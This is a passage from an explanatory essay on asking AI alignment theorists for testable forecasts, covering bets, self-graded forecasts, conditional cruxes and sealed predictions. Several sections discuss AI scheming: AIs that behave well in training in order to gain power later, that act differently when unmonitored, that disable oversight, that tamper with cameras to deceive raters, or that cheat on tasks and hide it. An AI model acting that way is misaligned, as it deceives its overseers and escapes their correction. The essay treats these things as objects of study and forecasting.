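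Barnett later added a note at the top of his post, stressing that he was not saying MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values. By then, many people had evidently read him that way. He also wrote that MIRI's current arguments matter far more than whether its arguments were mistaken ten years ago, although he still wanted people to admit when the evidence had changed.

People may instead have changed their minds as the technology changed. A footnote in Barnett's post quotes Bensinger saying that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to get so good with language so early, before it could match humans in general science, and that this had changed some of their views. Barnett guessed that their earlier expectation explained the older pessimism, since someone who expects AI to understand ordinary language only shortly before it becomes dangerous won't count on that understanding to help.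 As evidence, he cited a 2010 exchange in which Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

### What the quotations can settle

The old texts show that MIRI's researchers had written, years before GPT-4, that an AI could understand what people want without wanting the same things, so they didn't invent this distinction to escape an embarrassing result. They had also presented the complexity of human values as a reason to expect alignment to be hard, and at least two of them had been surprised by how early language ability arrived.

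Most of the dispute depends on how much of the difficulty MIRI attributed to each problem, which the texts don't show. Suppose a researcher in 2016 thought there was a 50% chance that people would solve Barnett's first problem in time and, if they did, a 10% chance of getting a powerful AI to pursue the result, for an overall 5% chance of success. If GPT-4 then solved the first problem, the researcher should have doubled this to 10%. Another researcher who gave the first problem a 95% chance, and the second the same 10%, would have started at 9.5% and should have moved only to 10%. Both could honestly have written in 2016 that the first problem would be no easy task.

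The texts also don't show what would have counted as solving the problem. Barnett thought it was enough to judge outcomes about as well as an average person, and argued that Yudkowsky's story of the wish implied the same standard. Bensinger asked what this gained anyone, since programmers could always have had their AI ask a human. Barnett replied that having the function in a computer was considerably more valuable than being able to ask a human. Nobody had said in 2016 which of these standards applied, so in 2023 each man could choose the one that seemed natural to him.

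This makes it hard to accuse either side of bad faith. MIRI's researchers had published talks, papers and blog posts for more than a decade, for different audiences and in changing vocabulary. Both sides will find support for their views if they search a record that large.

To avoid a repeat, Barnett offered to write down a precise prediction and bet on it with anyone who doubted that AI systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as humans do. Such a bet could settle whether the first problem is solved, but not how hard MIRI thought it was in 2016.

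### A bet with written terms

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet with written terms. Image generators were then bad at *compositionality*, or putting the parts of a description together correctly. If you asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the generator might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander had written that he expected such problems to go away with a few months of research. A reader called Vitor thought that solving them would take close to human-level intelligence, and offered to bet.

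*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reproduces the terms of the bet, which were quite careful. On June 1, 2025, the two men would give the best available model five prompts and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if at least three of the prompts each produced at least one image that was right "in every particular". If the two disagreed, Gwern, an independent writer, would decide.

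In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), Alexander wrote that Google's Imagen model had succeeded on three prompts: a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Imagen wouldn't generate people, so he had asked for robots instead. He counted the robot farmer because it was wearing a little hat, and because he thought that asking for a robot had made the task harder. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI model, and hadn't counted its farmer because it stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside. Scoring the old model strictly and the new one leniently makes progress look faster, and Alexander was betting on fast progress.

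Alexander's readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI models, checked the result. Its staff first tried to guess the prompts from some of the images. Nobody mentioned a farmer or a cathedral for the basketball picture, and nobody guessed that the bell was on the llama's tail. Ten of them then judged whether each image matched its prompt. They split evenly on the best llama, most accepted the cat, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Surge AI concluded that the bet should continue, and Alexander agreed to wait.

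Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win the bet that year, with Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, as the judge. The community forecast was 90%. In January 2024, Chen's team tested newer models and judged that the best of them got two of five prompts right, so the forecast was wrong, with a Brier score of 0.81. Alexander reports that users of prediction markets, who had put the chance at 62%, were outraged, and one of them called Chen an asshole. They blamed Chen for the decision, though they had agreed beforehand that he would make it.

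By the end of 2024, Alexander had become a stricter judge than some of his readers. He gave a newer Imagen model three out of five, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave it four, probably for the same pictures. The two scores differed over whether the fox was wearing lipstick.

On June 1, 2025, the agreed end date of the bet, ChatGPT got all five prompts right, and Gwern ruled that Alexander had won. Gwern still had to decide whether the basketball was red, and he accepted it because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander wrote that the judges had probably been right to reject the earlier models.

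So the written terms worked, although they required an outside company, a named judge and a lot of heated argument. The Olympiad bet also needed one of its parties to explain which contest could settle it. In both cases people argued about whether a picture or a score met the terms, which is much easier to resolve than an argument about what somebody meant ten years ago. The terms also protected Vitor, because without them Alexander's sincere but generous reading would have stood, and his readers would have believed that AI had done in three months what took it at least another year.

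Alexander won the bet, but he had originally expected the problem to go away in a few months, and by Surge AI's count it was still there 19 months later. The three-year deadline he negotiated with Vitor was much safer.

### What did winning prove?

Alexander's 2025 post describes the bet as one on whether AI would "master" image compositionality. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, objected to this word in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025). He agreed that Alexander had won the bet, but said that passing five prompts was much weaker than mastering compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so the companies' training data could have included them. Marcus asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row.

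The terms were also easier than they looked. In 2022, a commenter on Marcus's site who appears to be Vitor wrote that judging the AI only on its best picture made its job too easy. He said he had realised this soon after making the bet but wouldn't pull out over it. A model that gets every detail right in only one image out of ten has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the five prompts are equally hard and independent, it has about a 77% chance of passing at least three and winning the bet.

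Alexander gave the model a harder prompt, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven, and reported that it couldn't get everything right. He thinks the failure resembles a person forgetting part of a long instruction, though he admits he can't prove it. Marcus thinks it shows that the model's competence isn't general. They saw the same kind of result and kept their views of what language models are, because neither had said what a win for Alexander would imply about that larger question. Marcus then forecast that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, but he gave no probability and didn't define "easy", so the same argument could happen again.

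### Grading your own forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, acknowledged her errors instead of reinterpreting them. In December 2024, she registered predictions for the end of 2025 in a survey run by a team called Sage, which wrote the questions and decided the answers. When she looked back, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every test of AI ability and badly underestimated revenue.

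Sage had told forecasters that leading AI companies' annualized revenue (December's revenue times twelve) was about $4.5 billion at the end of 2024. Cotra predicted about $17 billion for the end of 2025, and Sage put the actual figure at $30.5 billion. Cotra wrote that she had "completely bombed" the question.

She then considered two excuses. The first was that she had misread the question as asking for the year's total revenue. That total had come out very close to $17 billion, so the excuse would have turned her worst forecast into one of her best. But she realised she must have multiplied Sage's starting figure by the growth she expected, so her forecast did answer Sage's question, and she dropped the excuse.

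Her other explanation was that the starting figure was too low. A friend had looked into it and thought the true number was about $6.4 billion, which would mean revenue had grown about 4.8 times instead of 6.8 times. The growth she had expected would then have given about $24 billion, still too low, but by much less. She presented this as her best guess and left Sage's result as it was.

Cotra also had a feeling that in earlier years she had made the opposite mistake, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical usefulness. She could examine her 2025 errors in detail, but the earlier ones were hard to judge because she hadn't registered clear predictions.

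One honest self-assessment doesn't show that self-grading is reliable. Outsiders wrote and resolved Cotra's questions, while Turner was the only judge of his claim to have been "extremely prescient" about Golden Gate Claude. People who do badly and would rather not discuss it don't publish reviews of their forecasts, so the published reviews probably come from the more scrupulous forecasters. Some of Cotra's predictions for 2026 will be harder to judge, such as whether an AI can organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Where a direct test is impractical, she plans to rely on friends who understand current AI well.

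### When an excuse is legitimate

A theory rarely predicts anything by itself. To turn a theory about how AI systems acquire goals into a forecast about next year's models, you also have to make assumptions about how companies will train them, how people will test them, and how fast the technology will advance. Philosophers of science call these *auxiliary assumptions*. If the forecast fails, the theory or one of the assumptions could be wrong, so a theorist who blames an assumption may be right.

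Suppose you are 60% confident in a theory and 90% confident in an assumption, and the two are independent. If both are true, an event has a 95% chance of happening. Otherwise it has a 20% chance. If the event doesn't happen, your confidence in the theory should fall to about 19%, and the probability you give to the assumption being false should rise from 10% to about 20%, which makes a false assumption a possible explanation but not a likely one.

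Now suppose somebody checks the assumption separately. If they find it was false, your confidence in the theory should return to 60%, because the forecast didn't really test the theory. If they find it was true, your confidence should fall to about 9%.

A fairly simple test of an honest excuse is whether the person making it names an assumption that others can show to have failed without relying on the failed prediction, as the astronomer does by proposing a second planet. Cotra's starting figure is checkable in this way, because the companies' revenue in December 2024 doesn't depend on what she predicted, and anyone with better financial data can find out who was right. "My forecast almost came true" can pass too, if something like a vote count shows how close it was and the forecaster would accept the same excuse from an opponent. An expert who says only that some unexpected event must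 have got in the way fails the test, because they haven't named anything people could look for.

Alexander excused Imagen's failure to draw a robot farmer by saying that asking for a robot had made the prompt harder. Nobody could test this directly because Imagen wouldn't draw people, but Surge AI had also given the robot prompt to DALL-E 2. Some Surge staff thought DALL-E 2's robots looked more like farmers, and overall the staff slightly preferred DALL-E 2's pictures for that prompt. So the robot requirement doesn't seem to explain Imagen's failure.

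The test also applies to MIRI's surprise about language. Bensinger named a specific assumption, that AI wouldn't become this fluent before it could match humans in science, and anyone who used GPT-4 in 2023 could see that it was false. That makes it an honest failure, but a theorist who explains a failure by a false assumption also has to accept what follows from its being false. If MIRI's researchers once thought it would be hard to obtain a good account of human values partly because language ability would come too late to help, then seeing it arrive early should have made them somewhat more optimistic about that problem. This is the most defensible part of Barnett's case, and it doesn't require anyone to have misremembered what they said.

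The claim that GPT-4 understands human values without caring about them is different, because in 2023 there was no agreed way to look inside a model and see what it cared about. MIRI had distinguished understanding from caring long before, so the claim wasn't an excuse invented afterwards. But GPT-4's sensible answers couldn't show whether it was true, since people on both sides expected a model like GPT-4 to give them.

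## Which forms of the requirement do the least damage?

Critics can ask for predictions in ways that make each of the four distortions less likely. Nobody seems to have tested any of these remedies on conceptual alignment researchers, so the evidence comes from forecasting projects and from a few researchers who have tried something similar on their own.

### Two probabilities instead of one

The simplest remedy for safe predictions is to have the theorist write the probability under a rival view next to their own. Claim A from the earlier table would then read "97%, against 96% on the other view", and even a reader who knew nothing about the subject could see that it tested almost nothing. The theorist may guess the rival number badly or choose a view that nobody holds, so a named opponent should ideally supply the number. That takes some of the opponent's time, and they gain little by helping.

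The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* mentions a related idea, "counterpart credences", that its researchers were still exploring. It would measure how much the people worried about AI would change their views if the sceptics were right about how likely an event is, and how much the sceptics would change theirs if the worried group were right.

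McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) ran a small test of a method with a similar purpose. In *Conditional Trees*, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these questions against the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. For each question, the raters estimated how likely the event was and what they would believe after learning whether it happened. These estimates give the question's *value of information*, which is how much learning the answer should change someone's belief on average.

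Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths that people fail to respond to effectively, had 6.3% of the maximum possible value, while the best popular question had 0.28%. The platforms weren't trying to find informative questions, but the difference suggests that people rarely come up with such questions unless somebody asks for them.

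The best question would resolve in the worried experts' favour only after a great many people had died. The second-best, which would give more warning, is whether AI systems will, by 2030, do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

The raters were mostly sceptical about AI risk, so the ranking reflects what would change sceptics' minds. The experts cared more about whether anyone had managed to align an advanced AI. The method also takes a lot of labour, which McCaslin and colleagues call their main limitation. They suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

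### Permission to have no forecast

If the need to forecast something pushes researchers towards questions they can check soon, critics can reduce the pressure by accepting "no near-term forecast, for this reason" as an answer. The reason has to be specific, or everyone will give that answer.

A good form of the requirement lets theorists decline to make a forecast if they can show that it wouldn't help to test their view against a named rival's. An observation can't favor either view if both gave it the same probability. The theorist would have to explain why the two views give the same probabilities to everything until some stage of AI development, and name the earliest event on which they differ. Opponents could then challenge the refusal by finding an earlier one. If they find one, the theorist has to forecast it or explain why it doesn't count.

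Other people object to giving a single probability at all. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die whose faces you can only partly see. You know that one face has a star and that three others might. It is reasonable to say that your confidence of rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of only one, and that the chance a star *could* come up is 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance of this kind, and that people should report both numbers, which mathematicians call belief and plausibility respectively.

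Giving a range of probabilities is honest, but if the range is wide you give up the chance to be proved right. If your range for an event runs from 1/6 to 4/6 and your rival says 1/2, the event could favour your rival by 3 to 1 or favour you by 4 to 3, so neither of you can claim credit when it happens. Giving up that chance seems fair as long as you don't also claim to be nearly certain of the conclusion.

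### Checks that are not predictions

A researcher without a forecast can offer readers another check, such as a proof, which can settle at least part of an argument. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and hopes that a large amount of it will help with the conceptual research that can't be evaluated in those ways.

Christiano, who made the Olympiad bet with Yudkowsky, has described a research method that relies on counterexamples. He wants a way of training AI that works however the facts about neural networks turn out, so he alternates between proposing a training method and telling a story about how it could produce an AI that deceives people and resists correction. One plausible story is enough to reject the training method, and nobody has to estimate how probable the story is.

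For example, a company might train an AI to predict what its cameras will show after each possible action and to choose plans whose results people rate highly. In Christiano's story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the people rating its plans. It finds a plan that tampers with the cameras, and people see a future that looks better than any real one.

Christiano and others can check the stories. One involved an AI that modelled the world in terms of atoms. Christiano refuted it by argument alone when he found that it was inconsistent, because the AI would have had to simulate the computer it was running on in full detail. He thought a more complicated version of the problem survived. He compared the method to early cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into exact definitions.

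The weak point of this approach is its requirement that a failure story be "plausible". One researcher objected that he could answer every proposal with the same worry, that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought a training method produces. The reply was that a story has to describe how something bad happens. That rules out the laziest objections, but people still have to judge which stories are believable. Christiano himself thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experiments would matter. This approach can show that a training method isn't safe in all circumstances, but it can't show that disaster is likely.

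*Retrodiction*, or showing that a theory fits facts people already know, takes less work and is easier to abuse. Suppose a fact has a 5% chance of fitting any one version of a worthless theory. A theorist who tries 20 independent versions has a 64% chance of finding at least one that fits (1 − 0.95²⁰). Readers who see only the successful version will find the fit impressive. Theorists could reduce the problem by reporting how many versions they tried, or by letting a critic choose the facts.

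In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Tetlock and two colleagues recommend *reciprocal scoring*, which measures how well forecasters predict one another's judgements. It can score forecasts on questions that resolve too late to be useful, and even judgements of how informative a near-term question is. For conceptual alignment research, the danger is that a group whose members all make the same mistake could score very well, and a theorist with an unusual but correct view would have to predict other people's errors to do well.

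### Sealed forecasts

A forecaster who worries about lock-in can commit to a forecast without showing it to anyone. The usual method relies on a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. *Dropping hashes* explains that changing even one letter of the text changes the hash completely, and that nobody can work backwards from a hash to a text that matches it. The steps are simple:

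1. Write the forecast, including its date and the criteria for resolving it.
2. Add a long string of random characters to the end.
3. Run the whole text through a standard hash function, such as SHA-512.
4. Publish the hash somewhere that records the date.
5. When the forecast is due, publish the text and the random characters, so that anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

The random characters stop people from guessing the sealed text. If the text is only "I give 70% to X by 2028", a reader can hash the same sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 to see which matches. Adding 100 random letters and digits leaves about 10¹⁷⁹ possibilities for the random part alone.

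A forecaster can still cheat by sealing many forecasts and opening only the right ones. With ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 sealed texts cover every possible combination of answers, so one of them will be entirely correct. To prevent this, forecasters should publish in plain text how many forecasts they have sealed, what each one is about and when they will open it. The tool described in *Sealed predictions a solution* also stores the encrypted text and keeps it locked until a reveal date, while anyone can see the hash and the subject. Users have to trust whoever runs the tool to keep the text safe and private.

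Nobody seems to have tested whether sealing reduces lock-in. It should help people who are afraid of looking inconsistent or of bad press, since no audience can see their forecasts. They can also seal a new forecast every few months and open them all together, which would show each change of mind and its date. But the students who guessed the number of peas in a bowl became slower to adjust after writing an estimate that only the experimenter saw, so sealing may not remove all of the lock-in. Sealing also makes a forecast much less useful to readers, because they can't see it. It seems most useful for people who would otherwise publish nothing, including those who think their ideas about building advanced AI are too dangerous to describe.

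### Records that reward revision

An open forecast can resist lock-in if the scoring penalizes slow updating, as it did in Tetlock's tournaments, where every day a forecaster kept an outdated estimate affected the score. Training may also help. Scientific American reports that an hour of training led forecasters to make smaller, more frequent changes. An alignment forum could copy part of this by showing the full history of an author's estimates beside the current one.

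Readers would have to learn how to interpret such a history, because a reasonable forecaster can revise in the same direction every time. Suppose you give a 20% chance to something happening within four years, and think it's equally likely to happen in any year if it hasn't happened already. If it doesn't happen, your forecast should fall each year, from 20% to about 15%, 11%, 5% and then zero. This steady fall is the most likely path from the start, but it's balanced by the one-in-five chance that your forecast will jump to 100%. Yudkowsky's complaint that Metaculus forecasters update in predictable directions is therefore weak evidence against them unless he can show that they also gave too little probability to surprises.

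Rewarding revision for its own sake would instead encourage people to change their minds too much. Economists can test for this by comparing the sum of the squared changes in a forecast with the fall in its uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average. Someone who goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50%, up to 70% and back to 50% has moved by 0.16 in total and removed no uncertainty. One such path could be bad luck, but a long record of them means the forecaster is reacting to noise. Economists who applied the test to a panel of expert predictions found too much movement on average. So the record should reward accuracy over time and treat revisions as normal, without giving points for them.

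### Saying beforehand what would change your mind

In Alexander's bet, written criteria and a named judge helped prevent reinterpretation, though only after a long argument. Even careful wording leaves gaps. A reader of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk complained that some passages discussed human extinction, which he thought perhaps a fifth as likely as other extremely bad outcomes. He also couldn't tell whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that represented their interests. Criteria and judges settle only whether the event happened. To learn what it means for the theory, readers need the author to have written down how each outcome would change their view.

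Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has come close to doing this for *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training to gain power later. In October 2024 he drafted the core of an essay on how he expected new evidence to change his view of scheming. In 2026 another researcher suggested that thoughtful people had once expected models as capable as today's to be misaligned in ways they aren't, and should now be more optimistic. Greenblatt partly agreed, but thought the change should be fairly small, and tried to reconstruct what he had believed.

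He could point to an unpublished plan from the same month, which gave about a 4% chance of scheming in an AI significantly more capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview but trained in much the same way. For models at the level of Mythos Preview, he tentatively thought he would have said 2%. Someone who expects so little scheming at this stage learns little from not finding any. If they gave scheming a 25% chance overall, including that 2%, ruling out the 2% would lower their estimate only to about 23% (0.23/0.98).

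Greenblatt also listed his mistakes. He had expected companies not to release models that obviously cheat on their tasks, because he thought the cheating would be easy to train away. He would also have expected models that cheat this much to hide it more often and to be less willing to admit it when asked. He had made no prediction about whether models would work out how their training scores them and optimize for the score, and he wrote that it was "hard to call" how the outcome compared with what he would have said.

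He also says what would change his mind in future. His estimate depends heavily on how well an AI can think through complicated plans without showing its reasoning. He has become less worried about scheming before AI can fully automate AI research, mostly because he now thinks companies are less likely to adopt designs with hidden reasoning before then. Outsiders can watch for companies adopting such designs.

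*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* describes a similar revision, from the roughly 25% its author "might have guessed in 2022" to about 15%, for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold. Evidence favouring the optimists by about 1.9 to 1 would produce that change. The author gives detailed reasons for it, and says that they matter much less for vastly superhuman AI. But the 25% is a later reconstruction of a guess that the author may never have made. Greenblatt's dated notes are better evidence of his earlier views, and they would be better still if he had published them at the time.

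A statement of this kind also has to be self-consistent, meaning that your present confidence must equal the average of your possible future confidences, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Carlsmith points out that you should therefore never think it more than 50% likely that your confidence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If you are 5% confident in a theory and say you would go to 50% if some event happened, you can't also give that event a 20% chance, because the average would then be at least 10%.

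### One claim, written three ways

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that a very wide range of goals would lead an AI to do well in training if that is a good way to gain power. He put the probability of scheming at 25% for goal-directed AIs that companies train with standard methods and that are sophisticated enough to scheme. Suppose a believer adopts this figure for the first AIs able to replace the best human researchers, and a sceptic says 5%. A critic asks the believer for a testable prediction. The believer's and sceptic's numbers from here on are invented.

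The believer first makes a safe prediction: "By the end of 2027, researchers will publish another experiment in which a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is monitoring it." Researchers have already published at least one. The believer gives the prediction a 99% chance and the sceptic gives it 98%, so if it came true, the result would favour the believer by about 1.01 to 1.

The second attempt is easy to resolve: "At the end of 2027, the highest-scoring model on a particular public honesty benchmark will score above 95%." Anyone could check the result on the benchmark's website, and nobody knows it yet. But an honest model would score well, and so would a scheming model that recognised the benchmark. Both sides therefore give the prediction a 70% probability, and the result favours neither.

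The third attempt is a conditional crux: "By the end of 2028, at least two of three named outside teams will conclude that a model from a leading company behaved well in training to protect aims it expected to pursue later, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so." Each side then estimates the probability of this outcome if the larger claim about scheming is true, and if it is false.

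| Invented numbers | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the larger claim today | 25% | 5% |
| Probability of the event if the claim is true | 40% | 40% |
| Probability of the event if the claim is false | 10% | 2% |
| Overall probability of the event | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Probability of the claim if the event happens | 57% | 51% |
| Probability of the claim if it doesn't | 18% | 3% |

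The first three rows are each side's opinions, and the rest are calculated from them. The believer's overall probability for the event is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 0.175. If the event happens, the believer's confidence rises to 0.10/0.175, or 57%. The two sides are 20 percentage points apart today, and would be six points apart if the event happened and 15 if it didn't. The outcome would also give some evidence of who had the better picture of AI in the meantime, favouring the believer by about 4.5 to 1 if the event happened and the sceptic by about 1.2 to 1 if it didn't.

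Real cruxes will probably close less of the gap than this one, which closes between a quarter and a third of it on average. The best one Rosenberg and colleagues found in eight weeks closed about 5%.

The third version is also much harder to write. The teams have to agree on what counts as behaving well *in order to* protect an aim. Researchers don't all use "scheming" in the same sense. One researcher, whose group tests models for scheming, counts direct covert action, such as an AI disabling its own oversight. The teams may also use different categories to describe the world. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises this as a problem for lists of conditional questions, and suggests taking the other person's whole model and putting your own probabilities into it.

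If the believer thinks that any AI capable of scheming will be good at hiding it, the 40% in the second row might fall to 12%, compared with 10% if the claim is false. A positive finding would then favour the claim by only 1.2 to 1. The table would show that this event is a poor test of the view, and the believer should say so and give a reasoned refusal instead.

### Requiring forecasts or inviting them

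The best argument for requiring predictions, rather than inviting them, is that volunteers are unrepresentative. People who like forecasting and expect to do well will offer numbers, while those with the most to lose stay silent, and readers can't tell which of the silent ones are overconfident. Having everyone who publishes on a forum fill in the same two lines would also remove the insult of being challenged by a particular critic, and it would let readers compare the answers.

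The best case for inviting forecasts rather than requiring them is that people who have to produce a number will produce one even if they have nothing to predict, which leads to safe predictions and convenient topics. An invitation draws forecasts from people who think they have one worth making, as Turner's list of questions about the maze-solving mouse did. It also lets other people forecast, so the theorist doesn't have to. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites anyone to forecast whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, whether four of the most informative events from the interviews will happen, and how each event would change the first answer.

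Software may soon make it much easier to get testable predictions from papers. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) presents a system that turns a research paper into yes-or-no forecasting questions and estimates their probabilities, with AI agents reviewing the questions. An editor could run such a system on every submission. But if a conceptual paper has no consequences that people can check soon, a system built to produce questions will probably produce safe ones.

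Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same group of researchers. A reasonable compromise would be to invite authors to name an event on which they and a specific opponent disagree, with both probabilities, and to require those who don't have one yet to explain why and say what else a reader can check. Tetlock's experiments on accountability suggest asking for this before publication, while authors are still deciding what they think.
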